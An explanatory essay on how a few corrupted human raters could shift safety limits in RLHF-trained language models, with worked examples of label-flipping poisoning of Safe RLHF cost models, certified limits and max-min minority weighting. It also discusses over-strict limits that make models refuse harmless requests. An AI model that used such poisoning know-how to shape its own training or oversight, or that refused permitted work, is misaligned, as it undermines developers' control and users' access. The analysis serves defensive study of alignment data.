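# How manipulating a few raters can shift a language model's safety constraint

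## How human ratings become a safety limit, and how few people supply them

A large language model writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, which it learns to do from an enormous body of human writing. That writing includes abuse, falsehood and advice on committing crimes, so a model trained only to predict words would not be safe to release as an assistant. Developers therefore add a stage of training in which people, called raters, judge the model's answers. Many papers call them annotators or labelers.

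The model learns from some ratings which of two answers is more useful, and from others what it should not write at all. The second kind of rating produces a safety constraint, a limit that should hold however useful the forbidden answer would be. Anyone who can corrupt those ratings may be able to shift the limit for every user of the model. Whether a few raters could do so depends on how training turns their ratings into a limit and on how many other people rated the same things.

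### From comparisons to a trained model

The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one rater judged the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single score for how well it meets the criterion. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they need the same kind of data from the same kind of people.

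Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, as Dai, Pan and colleagues explain in *Safe RLHF* (2023). If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Only the gap between the scores matters. With scores of 2 and 1 the gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

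Fitting runs the formula backwards. The developer already has the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. Suppose ten raters compare A with B and seven choose A. The best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. If one of the seven switches to B, the gap falls to the logarithm of 6/4, about 0.41, so a single vote has cut it by more than half. Now let a thousand raters split 700 to 300. One switched vote moves the gap from 0.847 to 0.843. What protects the estimate in the second case is simply the presence of the other 999 people. (A real reward model is a neural network and does not keep a separate score for each pair, so a vote on one pair also shifts the scores of similar responses that nobody compared.)

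In the final step, the model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives a prompt and writes a response. The reward model gives the complete response a single score, and the training algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce responses that scored better than expected. Dai and colleagues, like most others, add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. No rater has to look at these new responses. If the reward model has learned a mistake from its raters, the training run repeats it on prompt after prompt.

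### Objective and constraint

In this simple form, RLHF has one objective, a number that training maximizes. Every label helps shape that number, so the other labels mostly outweigh a false one.

*Safe RLHF* uses separate models to score helpfulness and harm. Raters ranked responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness, and they also marked each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm judgements trained a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is, with zero as the line between safe and unsafe. The language model was then trained to earn the highest average reward while keeping the average cost below a set threshold. (Dai and colleagues first apply the limit to every response, but then use the average because a stricter condition is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.) While the average cost is above the threshold,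 training keeps increasing the weight given to harm, called a Lagrange multiplier. Once the cost falls below the threshold, the weight decreases.

The harm labels limit which answers the model can be trained to give. Another ten thousand helpfulness ratings in favour of a frank answer to a medical question would raise its reward, but only harm labels can change which answers the cost model treats as harmful.

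Errors in the labels behind a safety constraint average out as they do in any other labels, so the constraint is not inherently fragile. In *Safe RLHF*, the harm data covered the same question-and-answer pairs as the helpfulness data, so harm labels were no scarcer overall. But labels become scarcer when the limit is divided into categories of harm. Raters on that project checked each pair against 14 categories, from hate speech to animal abuse, and could call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The model learns about self-harm mainly from the labels on examples about self-harm.

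In a hypothetical training set of 200,000 labels, 400 determine where the limit on self-harm lies. These 400 labels are the constraint-defining dataset, and the people who supplied them form a rater subgroup, which may be very small. Someone who corrupts 60 of the 400 has changed 0.03% of the whole training set but 15% of the constraint-defining dataset. What matters for the limit is the 15%, which is called the local contamination.

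A developer can also enforce a limit with a safety classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or responses and flags the harmful ones. It too learns from labelled examples, and a mistake in those examples affects every conversation the classifier screens.

Harm labels are the most obvious case of a few people deciding for everybody, but it can happen elsewhere. Some training methods give each group of people its own objective and concentrate on whichever group the model currently serves worst, which amounts to a max-min objective. Coyne cites a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that prioritises groups with worse cumulative loss. If the worst-off group is a minority with only a few raters, their ratings steer the whole model for as long as that group stays worst off.

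Finally, developers check or calibrate an AI judge, a language model that rates in people's place, against a small set of expert ratings. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that see the world from the user's viewpoint, set its judge's harm threshold by comparing the judge's decisions with the majority vote of three people on 225 examples. *IndicSafe* (2026), which tests safety in South Asian languages, had eighteen bilingual annotators check a 5% sample of its judge's work, and *MME-Safety* (2026) gave 35 annotators 20 samples each. All three use their judges to test models, not to train them, so these people decided only what counts as a failure.

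### How concentrated the ratings have been

The most telling published figures on how few people supply this data are four years old. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic hired 324 US workers, 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to try to provoke its models into bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming. The workers made 38,961 attempts. About 50 people made about 80% of them, averaging some 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

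The workers were also the raters. At every turn of the conversation, the model offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues left the definition of "harmful" to the workers because they considered the concept complex and subjective. Anthropic used the picks from attacks on one 52-billion-parameter model to train a model that scores harmlessness, and used the scores both to filter replies and to train new models by reinforcement learning. A few dozen people's own judgments of harm therefore had a large influence on the result. The size of that influence is uncertain because the 80% figure covers attacks on every model in the study, and the subset that trained the scorer, a little under half of the total, may have been more or less concentrated among a few workers.

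Nothing in the study suggests that any of these people cheated, though some cut corners. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum per set of five conversations, and a few reused a template to ask for insults, changing only the target and the first letter. Honest people also disagreed a good deal. When three other reviewers judged how successful a sample of 1,000 attacks had been, agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

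The Peking University projects behind *Safe RLHF* and its datasets worked with smaller, more closely managed teams. In Ji, Liu and colleagues' *BeaverTails* (2023), over 70 crowdworkers labelled question-and-answer pairs for harm. The first release had 30,207 pairs, each labelled by one worker, and the researchers used this release for their training experiments. A later, larger release averaged 3.34 workers per pair. Workers agreed on whether a pair was safe about 82% of the time, but they agreed on which of two responses was less harmful only about 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

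For *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues hired raters through a single local data firm. About 200 candidates took a test, and the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answer key passed. The firm checked every finished batch of labels. The researchers then sampled at least a tenth of each batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. A process like this removes careless raters and those who misunderstand the task. It deliberately allows a modest rate of disagreement, because the researchers thought full agreement was neither achievable nor affordable.

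Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, used even fewer people. A little over 28 annotators (28 of them full-time, according to the labour statement) worked with an AI system to label 265,000 question-and-answer pairs under 19 categories of harm. If the pairs were divided evenly and each labelled once, each person would have handled more than 9,000.

Datasets from 2025 and 2026 still rely on few raters. *Aegis2.0* (2025) reports that the chip company NVIDIA built a corpus for training safety classifiers with an average of twelve annotators at any given time over six months. Eight had a background in creative writing and four in engineering. The total number of annotators was higher if people joined and left during that period. Each item received at least three labels, with 74% agreement. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) audits the released files and counts 30,007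 training rows. All of them have a human label on the prompt, but only 4,682 have one on the model's response.

The smallest team of raters labelled AIMS, a dataset for training safety classifiers that Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues presented in *Paved with True Intents* (2026). Six university students did all the labelling as part of their coursework, at a median of 57 seconds an item. They labelled only borderline prompts, where the position of a safety limit is in question. An existing set of classifiers had given each prompt between a 35% and a 65% chance of being harmful. Ferrao and colleagues divided that range into six equal parts and assigned one to each student. Of the 1,275 prompts that survived filtering, 225 received labels from more than one person. A single student decided whether each of the other 1,050 was harmful.

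The labels depended on who assigned them. The students reversed the original label on 27.5% of prompts, in both directions. Classifiers trained on the students' labels then did slightly better on outside tests than classifiers trained on the original ones (0.811 against 0.800 on a standard accuracy score), so the small team seems to have done good work. AIMS is evidence that six people's labels are enough to shape a competitive classifier, which is welcome if those people label honestly.

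All of these are research datasets that anyone can inspect. The numbers are much harder to find for the models that most people use. The crowd-worker section of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages these workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It does not give their number or how the work is divided among them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen developers on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. A large company may well employ thousands of raters, but the deciding number, how many of them label any one category of harm, would still be unknown.

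### Who could corrupt a limit, and to what end

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change what a model learns. It is hard to identify in ratings, because a label that looks wrong may only be unusual. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, as at OpenAI in 2022, which screened applicants by how often they agreed with its researchers. They may supply independent evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide what the model should do, as representatives of the public. Disagreement with the developer is an error in the first role, but can be the reason for consulting raters in the third. A better test of corruption than disagreement is whether the label gives the rater's honest answer to the question asked. But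 a dataset doesn't show whether a label is honest, and a dishonest one does not stand out where honest raters agree 61% of the time.

The weakest attacker is one rater with one account, who controls only the labels on the items assigned to them. In AIMS, that would have been about 320 prompts, most of which no one else labeled. Several raters acting together, or one person using several accounts (a Sybil attack), can also outvote the other raters on items that three or four people label. A data supplier can influence more labels than either. The firm that supplied data for *Safe RLHF* recruited and trained the workers, assigned the tasks and did the first quality check, so if it had been dishonest, the only remaining check would have been the researchers' own sample. A platform that passes work between companies and raters could in principle change labels after raters submit them.

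These attackers also differ in what they can do to the data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed set of comparisons, making the losing response the winner. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) distinguishes this attacker from a stronger one who can insert or replace whole comparisons, including the prompt and responses. Ordinary raters can also have more power than flipping labels. In Anthropic's 2022 project, the workers wrote the prompts as well as judging the replies, so each of them influenced which questions the data contained.

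Any estimate of how likely this is still rests on assumption. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned preference data for image generators, acknowledges that although preference data does come from crowds of hired workers, the attacker's access to that workforce is a premise of the study, "not a verifiable fact".

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two kinds of attack. One inserts chosen content, such as a brand name. The other worsens some aspect of the model's alignment, for example by making it more toxic or less useful. An attack on a safety limit is the second kind, and it can loosen or tighten the limit. Someone who wants the model's help with fraud would want harmful answers to count as safe. Someone who wants to suppress a subject, or to make a competitor's product annoy its users, would want harmless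 answers to count as harmful, so that the model refuses reasonable requests.

A tightened limit may be harder to notice than a loosened one. Dai and colleagues point out that a refusal can count as safe even if it helps no one. A model that refuses too much will therefore do well on a test that counts only harmful answers. Its developer will see the damage only by also measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests.

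## How corrupted harm labels move the limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al.) gives the formula for each step between a harm label and the trained model, which makes it a good case for tracing the effect of a false label.

### Where the zero line comes from

The cost model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a harm ranking and two safe/unsafe labels. Write C(A) for the cost of response A, and σ(z) for 1 / [1 + exp(−z)], the curve from Bradley and Terry's formula. If raters judged A more harmful than B, the pair adds this much to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can:

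−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s(A) × C(A)) − log σ(s(B) × C(B))

Here s is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term shrinks as A's cost rises above B's. It depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would not change it. The other two terms set the zero point, because they shrink when unsafe responses have costs above zero and safe ones have costs below it. Dai and colleagues explain a safety label as another comparison, between the response and an imaginary borderline response whose cost is zero.

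Based on the safety labels alone, the best-fitting cost for a given kind of response is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labels marking it "harmful". An even split gives a cost of 0, a share of 60% gives 0.41, and 99% gives 4.6. Because the zero line falls where raters are evenly divided, anyone who changes that division can move responses across it.

### What a unit of slack is worth

The developer next trains the language model on a constrained problem:

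maximize (average reward), subject to (average cost) + d ≤ 0

The number d is a safety margin that the developer chooses. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in the first of their three training rounds and to 3 in the other two, so the last two rounds required an average cost of −3 or lower.

Suppose corrupted labels lower every learned cost by the same amount, b. In terms of the honest costs, the condition becomes (average cost) − b + d ≤ 0. This is the original condition with d − b in place of d, so the false labels loosen the limit just as lowering d by b would. A drop of 3 would cancel the whole margin in the later rounds, even though d would still be set to 3 in the configuration file.

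To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues fold the limit into a single expression called a Lagrangian. Training looks for the language model that makes it as small as possible, while the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, moves to make it as large as possible:

−(average reward) + λ × [(average cost) + d]

In practice, training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ. The language model shifts towards responses with a high value of reward minus λ times cost. Then λ rises if the bracketed term is positive and falls if it is negative. A uniform drop in costs does not change which of two responses has the lower cost, so it affects the language model only through λ. The bracketed term turns negative sooner, λ falls, and helpfulness counts for more in the next update.

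The multiplier also measures how much reward the extra slack buys. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call it a "shadow price for harmfulness", borrowing the economists' term for the gain from relaxing a limit by one unit. Their method, LARA, rests on a derivation that shows why. Let τ be the highest average cost allowed, which is −d in *Safe RLHF*. For any fixed λ, let g(λ) be the largest value that any model could reach of

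(average reward) − λ × [(average cost) − τ]

with the penalty for drifting from the starting model already taken off the reward. If some model can meet the limit with room to spare, the best reward obtainable under the limit equals the smallest value of g(λ). Call the multiplier at that point λ*. Since τ enters only through the product λτ, raising τ by a small amount b raises the best obtainable reward by about λ* × b. With λ* at 2, a false drop of 0.1 in every cost is worth 0.2 points of reward. If the model would have stayed inside the limit anyway, λ* is zero and the slack is worth nothing.

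The attackers therefore have nothing more to do once their labels are in. Training searches for reward, and wherever the limit was holding reward down, it will use the slack. (The derivation lets the model adopt any probabilities at all, which a real neural network only approximates.)

### Two raters out of ten

Real attackers would more likely lower the harm scores in one category than lower all of them equally. For example, a hypothetical developer might have 1,000,000 labels, of which 20,000 concern safety, including 2,000 on fraud. Ten people supplied 200 fraud labels each, and two of them agreed to call everything harmless. Those two supplied 0.04% of all the labels and 2% of the safety labels, but 20% of the fraud labels.

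Honest raters would call a certain kind of response harmful 60% of the time. The eight honest raters still do, but they supply only 80% of the labels, so the share falls to 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. The fitted cost drops from 0.41 to −0.08 and the response crosses the line. So does every response with an honest share between 50% and 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. (This assumes that the two labelled the same mix of responses as everyone else.) The band widens quickly as more raters join them:

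| Colluding raters out of ten | Share of all labels | Share of the category's labels | Responses that cross from harmful to safe, by honest share calling them harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 10% | 50% to 55.6% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 20% | 50% to 62.5% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 30% | 50% to 71.4% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 40% | 50% to 83.3% |

The damage depends on how many responses lie in the band, and the usual agreement figures are not enough to determine that number. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system for checking model outputs against written policies, takes the 82% agreement among BeaverTails raters as a sign that a fair number of cases are inherently borderline. That may be right, but the same figure is possible with no responses in the band. If raters were unanimous on 62% of responses and split 60 to 40 in favour of "harmful" on the rest, two raters would agree 82% of the time and more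 than a third of the responses would be in the band. Agreement would also be 82% if every response had an honest share of about 90% or about 10%, and then the two colluders could not change how any response was labelled.

The two colluders would still have changed the costs of plainly harmful responses, though, and by more. A response that honest raters call harmful 99% of the time has a cost of 4.6. With the colluders, the share falls to 79% and the cost to 1.3. The response still counts as harmful, but the limit applies to the average cost, and this response now adds much less to that average.

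Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the underlying weakness "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half of its responses are unsafe. They also started with a model whose average cost was already low enough while nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and found that further training under the average limit did not make it safer. In the fraud example, the corruption lets the same very safe answers offset about 3.4 times as many plainly harmful ones.

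Other categories can also use the slack created in the fraud category, because *Safe RLHF* has one cost model and one multiplier for all 14 harm categories. If fraud accounts for a tenth of the training prompts and false labels lower its costs by 2 on average, the overall average falls by 0.2, and costs in another category can rise enough to add that 0.2 back. This calculation uses fraud's share of the training prompts, which may be quite different from its share of the labels.

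Within the category, training favours the responses whose costs fell most. In the ideal solution that LARA derives for a fixed multiplier λ, cutting one response's cost by b multiplies its odds, relative to an unaffected response to the same prompt, by exp(λb/β), where β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Dai and colleagues began their first round with λ at 1 and β at 0.1. With those values, the drop from 0.41 to −0.08 would multiply the odds by nearly 130. This figure is a rough ceiling, because real training runs don't reach the ideal solution and λ would change along the way. Still, it shows why a response can become much more common without its cost falling far below the limit.

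The same false labels affect other forms of the limit differently. To prevent safety compensation, Peng and colleagues penalize every response with a positive cost and give no credit for negative costs. A low cost on a fraud answer can then no longer offset a high cost elsewhere. But the response that the colluders moved to −0.08 now carries no penalty, so the position of the zero line matters even more. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole range of the model's costs with the range for a reference model. Its formula contains only differences between the two, so a uniform drop would cancel out. But the fraud labels lower the cost of a borderline response by 0.49 and that of a plainly harmful one by 3.3, and that unevenness would not cancel out.

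### When the false labels are too strict

If the two raters call everything harmful, the share of harmful labels becomes 0.8 times the honest share plus 20 percentage points, so every response with an honest share between 37.5% and 50% moves to the harmful side. A response that 40% of honest raters would object to ends up at 52%. A plainly safe answer that only 1% of honest raters would call harmful goes from a cost of −4.6 to −1.3, so it offsets less harm elsewhere. The average cost rises, λ rises with it, and training pushes the model away from helpful answers across all categories to get back under the limit.

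A cost model can become too strict without any attack. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) scored 1,000 responses from a *Safe RLHF* model. The *Safe RLHF* cost model rated only 94 of them as safe. Their own cost model rated 786 as safe, and human experts confirmed 714 of those as safe. The *Safe RLHF* cost model marked one response as unsafe although it was a refusal to help someone break into government databases. The refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical", and Pandit and colleagues think the cost model reacted to such words and ignored their context.

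Pandit and colleagues supplied the experts and most of the prompts in that comparison. On the original project's test data, a cost model trained on all three rounds matched the raters' safety labels 86% of the time. The gap between the two results suggests that the limit can be roughly right on familiar material but far too strict on new prompts. An over-strict category is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

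### Which labels carry the weight

An attacker who can corrupt only some of the data would want to know whether the comparisons or the safety labels matter more. Dai and colleagues found both necessary. When they replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, training was much less efficient at making the language model harmless. The comparisons set the direction of training, and the safety labels determined when the multiplier rose or fell.

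Comparisons alone are a poor basis for a limit, because the safer of two answers may still be harmful. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had an AI judge check the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and the judge classed 82.2% of the "safer" answers as unsafe. Training directly on those comparisons mostly teaches a model to prefer one harmful answer to a worse one.

Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can still outweigh the safety labels. A prompt with k responses has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so comparisons outnumber labels by two to one at five responses, and by more as k grows. In their toy case, raters mark two responses as safe but consistently judge one of them slightly more harmful. The safer one has a cost of −0.9. With five responses, the comparisons raise the other's cost to about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero despite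 its "safe" label. If this were right, "safe" labels, whether honest or false, would have little effect on where the zero line falls.

The published formula doesn't support this. *Safe RLHF* computes its loss over pairs, and each pair includes the safety labels of both responses. With five responses, each appears in four pairs, so the loss counts its label four times, and the label terms increase in step with the comparisons. With one label for each comparison, the disputed response in the toy case settles at −0.45, halfway between its neighbour and zero, and it stays on the safe side however many responses there are. The problem could still arise if a developer counted each label only once. Otherwise the safety labels still determine where the zero line falls, and they are what an attacker would most want to corrupt.

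The comparisons offer some protection against false labels. If the two raters in the fraud example falsify their safety labels but rank responses honestly, the rankings still keep the cost of the worst answers well above that of the milder ones. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model lacks this protection because it learns only from safe/unsafe labels. It uses only 2,500 of them, so 250 false labels would be a tenth of its training data.

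### Certifying the wrong quantity

Some newer methods attach a statistical guarantee to the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, call theirs HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside before training and train a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit. The candidate then answers the reserved prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. From the m scores they calculate an upper bound on the average cost:

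(mean score) + t × (standard deviation of the scores) / √m

The value of t depends on the error rate that the developer will tolerate, which Chittepu and colleagues set to 10% in their experiments. If the bound is within the limit, the method releases the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The researchers prove that the chance of releasing a model that breaks the limit is at most the chosen error rate.

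In that proof, a language model breaks the limit if its average score from the learned cost model is too high. The proof remains valid if the labels used to train the cost model are corrupt, but it then guarantees compliance with a corrupted limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses separate symbols for the unknown true cost and the cost learned from raters, and assumes that the raters' comparisons follow the true cost. Colluding raters violate that assumption. If they have lowered the average score by b, an HC-RLHF certificate for a limit of τ shows only that the average under honest labels is probably below τ + b.

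More testing would not help. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 5 and there are 4,000 reserved prompts, as in Chittepu and colleagues' work. At a 10% error rate, the safety margin in the bound is about 0.10. If 5% of the prompts are about fraud and false labels have lowered their scores by 3, the average is 0.15 too low, which is more than the margin. With four times as many prompts, the margin would shrink to 0.05 but the average would still be 0.15 too low, so the developer would be more confident in a wrong number.

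The experiments have the same limitation. In 30 trials, HC-RLHF never released a model that broke the limit, as judged by the learned cost model on a larger set of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini, an outside AI judge, compare one pair of models' answers to 100 prompts. It found the HC-RLHF answer more harmless than the *Safe RLHF* one 46 times and less harmless 29 times. This is evidence of improvement from a source that the raters did not control, but it does not show whether either model is within the limit.

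HC-RLHF has a further problem with its zero line. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe/unsafe terms. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the costs for any one prompt could all shift up or down together without affecting the fit. This means no rater's judgement determines the zero line, although false safety labels can't corrupt it because there are no safety labels. The guarantee also assumes that people will send the released model the same mix of prompts as in the test. If fraud is 5% of the reserved prompts and 30% of what users ask, false labels on fraud prompts matter six times as much in use as in the test.

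In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit and colleagues replace the changing multiplier with a large fixed penalty and prove that a high enough penalty keeps the average cost within any chosen distance of the limit. This guarantee has the same limitation, because that average also comes from the learned cost model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan using learned simulations, lists a misspecified cost among the ongoing weaknesses of methods that limit average cost.

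A shared cost model can spread labeling errors to projects other than the one that collected the labels. The *Safe RLHF* cost model is public, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used it to supply the harm signal for training a small language model. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) used it to score how harmful trained models were. Nothing suggests that the *Safe RLHF* labels were dishonest. But if a team used the same corrupted cost model for both training and testing, the harmful answers that the corruption let through in training would also score well in testing.

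### What weakens the effect

The ten-rater calculation treats the fraud labels as the cost model's only information about fraud. The model has other information, so the calculation probably overstates the shift. Experiments with poisoned data are needed to measure how much of the effect remains.

Some of the extra information comes from other categories, because a cost model is a single neural network and what it learns about theft or forgery affects its scores for fraud. If honest labels from neighbouring categories had as much influence as another 2,000 fraud labels, the two colluders' share would fall from 20% to 10%, and the band of responses that cross the line would end at 55.6% instead of 62.5%. But the false labels would also slightly lower the scores for theft and forgery. The influence between categories may also be uneven, since Kumar and colleagues note that standard safety training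 on comparisons generalizes poorly to kinds of prompts that were not in the data.

The network also has leanings from pretraining before it sees any label. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten public reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Similar differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. Labels evidently adjust existing leanings rather than overwrite them, so a few hundred false labels may have less effect than their share of the data implies.

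That protection is probably weakest at the zero line. Dai and colleagues built their cost model from a pretrained language model but replaced its last layer with a new, randomly initialized one that outputs a single number. Pretraining could supply an idea of what fraud is, but the cost model had to learn from the raters the point at which a response about fraud becomes unacceptable.

Finally, a developer can add safeguards outside the trained model. Dai and colleagues recommend supplementing training with checks before and after the model answers. Whether these checks would stop the fraud answers depends on whose labels they use. LARA, for example, can generate several candidate responses while the model is answering and pick the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. If it uses the cost model that the two raters corrupted, it will favour the same answers that training did. A filter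 built on other people's labels could still catch the fraud answers.

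## Why protecting a minority's objective gives its raters more weight

The two colluders in the fraud example had a large effect because few other people had labelled fraud. Some training methods deliberately give a small group of raters extra weight so that the majority cannot outvote them. The risk is that this also increases the influence of any false ratings from that group.

### How averaging loses a small group

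Ordinary RLHF pools everybody's comparisons and fits one reward model to them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, worked out what happens when the raters come from groups with different tastes. Suppose group u supplies a share η_u of the comparisons and prefers response A to response B with probability p_u. Given unlimited data, the best-fitting single model predicts that A wins with probability

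p = η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …

When comparisons from all raters are pooled to train one reward model, a group that supplies 5% of them gets 5% of the weight. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward model and the one that would suit a given group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not reduce it.

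In one experiment, GPT-4 played the raters of two groups with conflicting preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was twice as large as the other, it predicted 73% of the majority's choices and 49% of the minority's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted only 42% of the minority's choices, which is worse than guessing. In another experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The language model trained on the pooled ratings wrote cheerful reviews that were too long.

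### Training for whoever is worst off

Their remedy comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The developer fits a separate reward model for each group. If F_u(π) is the average reward that language model π earns from group u's reward model, the max-min objective is

maximize over π: [the smallest of F₁(π), F₂(π), …] − β × (drift from the starting model)

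At each training step, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward, finds the lowest, and updates the language model to raise it. If another group then has the lowest average, the next update aims to raise that group's average instead.

The method helped the minority. GPT-4 judged the models on 50 test prompts, and the max-min model beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% of the time by the other's. Ordinary RLHF on ten-to-one data scored 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority.

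Developers often don't know which group a rater belongs to, so the method can also infer the groups. It assigns each rater to whichever reward model makes that person's choices most probable, refits each reward model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated raters from two groups, it sorted all of them correctly after four rounds.

### What one label is worth

A short derivation shows how much weight the max-min objective gives to each label. The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average, since one can always put all the weight on the lowest. The max-min problem is therefore a contest between a language model that maximizes a weighted average of the groups' rewards and an opponent who picks the weights to make it small. If the model can adopt any probabilities at all, a standard result called the minimax theorem allows the two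 sides to move in either order. It follows that there are fixed weights μ_u, adding up to 1, for which the max-min solution also maximizes

μ₁F₁(π) + μ₂F₂(π) + … − β × (drift from the starting model)

In pooled training, a group's weight is its share of the data, η_u. Here its weight is μ_u, which depends on how hard the group is to satisfy, not on how many labels it supplied. With N labels in total, each of the group's labels has a weight of μ_u/(η_u N) instead of 1/N, so each label's influence grows by a factor of μ_u/η_u. For a group with 5% of the labels, that factor is 20 if it is the only worst-off group, and 10 if it ties with another group and shares the weight equally.

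Suppose an attacker controls a share α of all the labels, and that all of the attacker's labels are in this group. The attacker then controls a share α/η_u of the group's labels (the local contamination). The false labels can move the pooled estimate of how often A beats B by at most α, but they can move the group's own estimate by as much as α/η_u.

Suppose a minority supplied 5,000 of 100,000 comparisons, and an attacker controls 500 of those 5,000. Honest raters in every group prefer A to B 70% of the time, and the attacker always picks B. In the pooled data, the attack lowers A's share from 70% to 69.65% and the gap between the two scores from 0.847 to 0.831. In the minority's data, it lowers the share to 63% and the gap to 0.532. If the minority has all the weight and β is 0.1, the value used in the first round of *Safe RLHF*, the attack cuts the odds of A against B in the ideal solution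 by a factor of about 23. With pooled training, it would cut them by a factor of about 1.2.

The weights also depend on the labels. False ratings that reward what the model rarely writes make the group look badly served, which pulls training towards it. If the false ratings instead praise what the model already writes, the group looks satisfied and loses weight, so its honest members lose their protection while they are still dissatisfied. Even without an attacker, it is hard to tell which group is worst off, because comparisons between responses determine each group's scores only up to an added constant. The result depends partly on how the developer aligns the groups' scales.

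The damage is somewhat limited because training gives the corrupted group extra weight only until another group does equally badly. An attacker soon loses that weight if the preference they give the group is easy to satisfy, but would keep it for longer if the preference were impossible to satisfy.

If the developer infers the groups from the ratings, an attacker could also join a group by rating like its members on most questions, without claiming a demographic identity. If the developer allows for enough groups, a block of accounts that rate in the same unusual way could form a group of its own, and contamination within that group would then be 100%.

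### A group of almost any size

Lee, Cho and Park (2026) prove a lemma in *Which Preferences to Train On?* showing that size matters little when the minimum determines the outcome. They study a single model that users steer by stating how much they care about each aim, such as 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness. The lemma is about a small region of such settings, but the same arithmetic applies to a small group of people.

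Suppose one model scores 0.9 with 99.9% of people and 0.5 with the remaining 0.1%, while a second scores 0.8 and 0.6 with the same groups. The first model's average is higher by 0.0998, but its lowest score is lower by 0.1. In general, if switching from the second model to the first raises the score by Δ for most people and lowers it by Δ for the lowest-scoring share ε, the average rises by (1 − 2ε)Δ while the minimum falls by Δ. The fall in the minimum does not depend on ε, so even a very small group can determine which model a minimax objective favors.

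That is what a neglected minority needs. But if false labels produced the low score, training would lower the score by 0.1 for 99.9% of people to fix a problem that nobody has.

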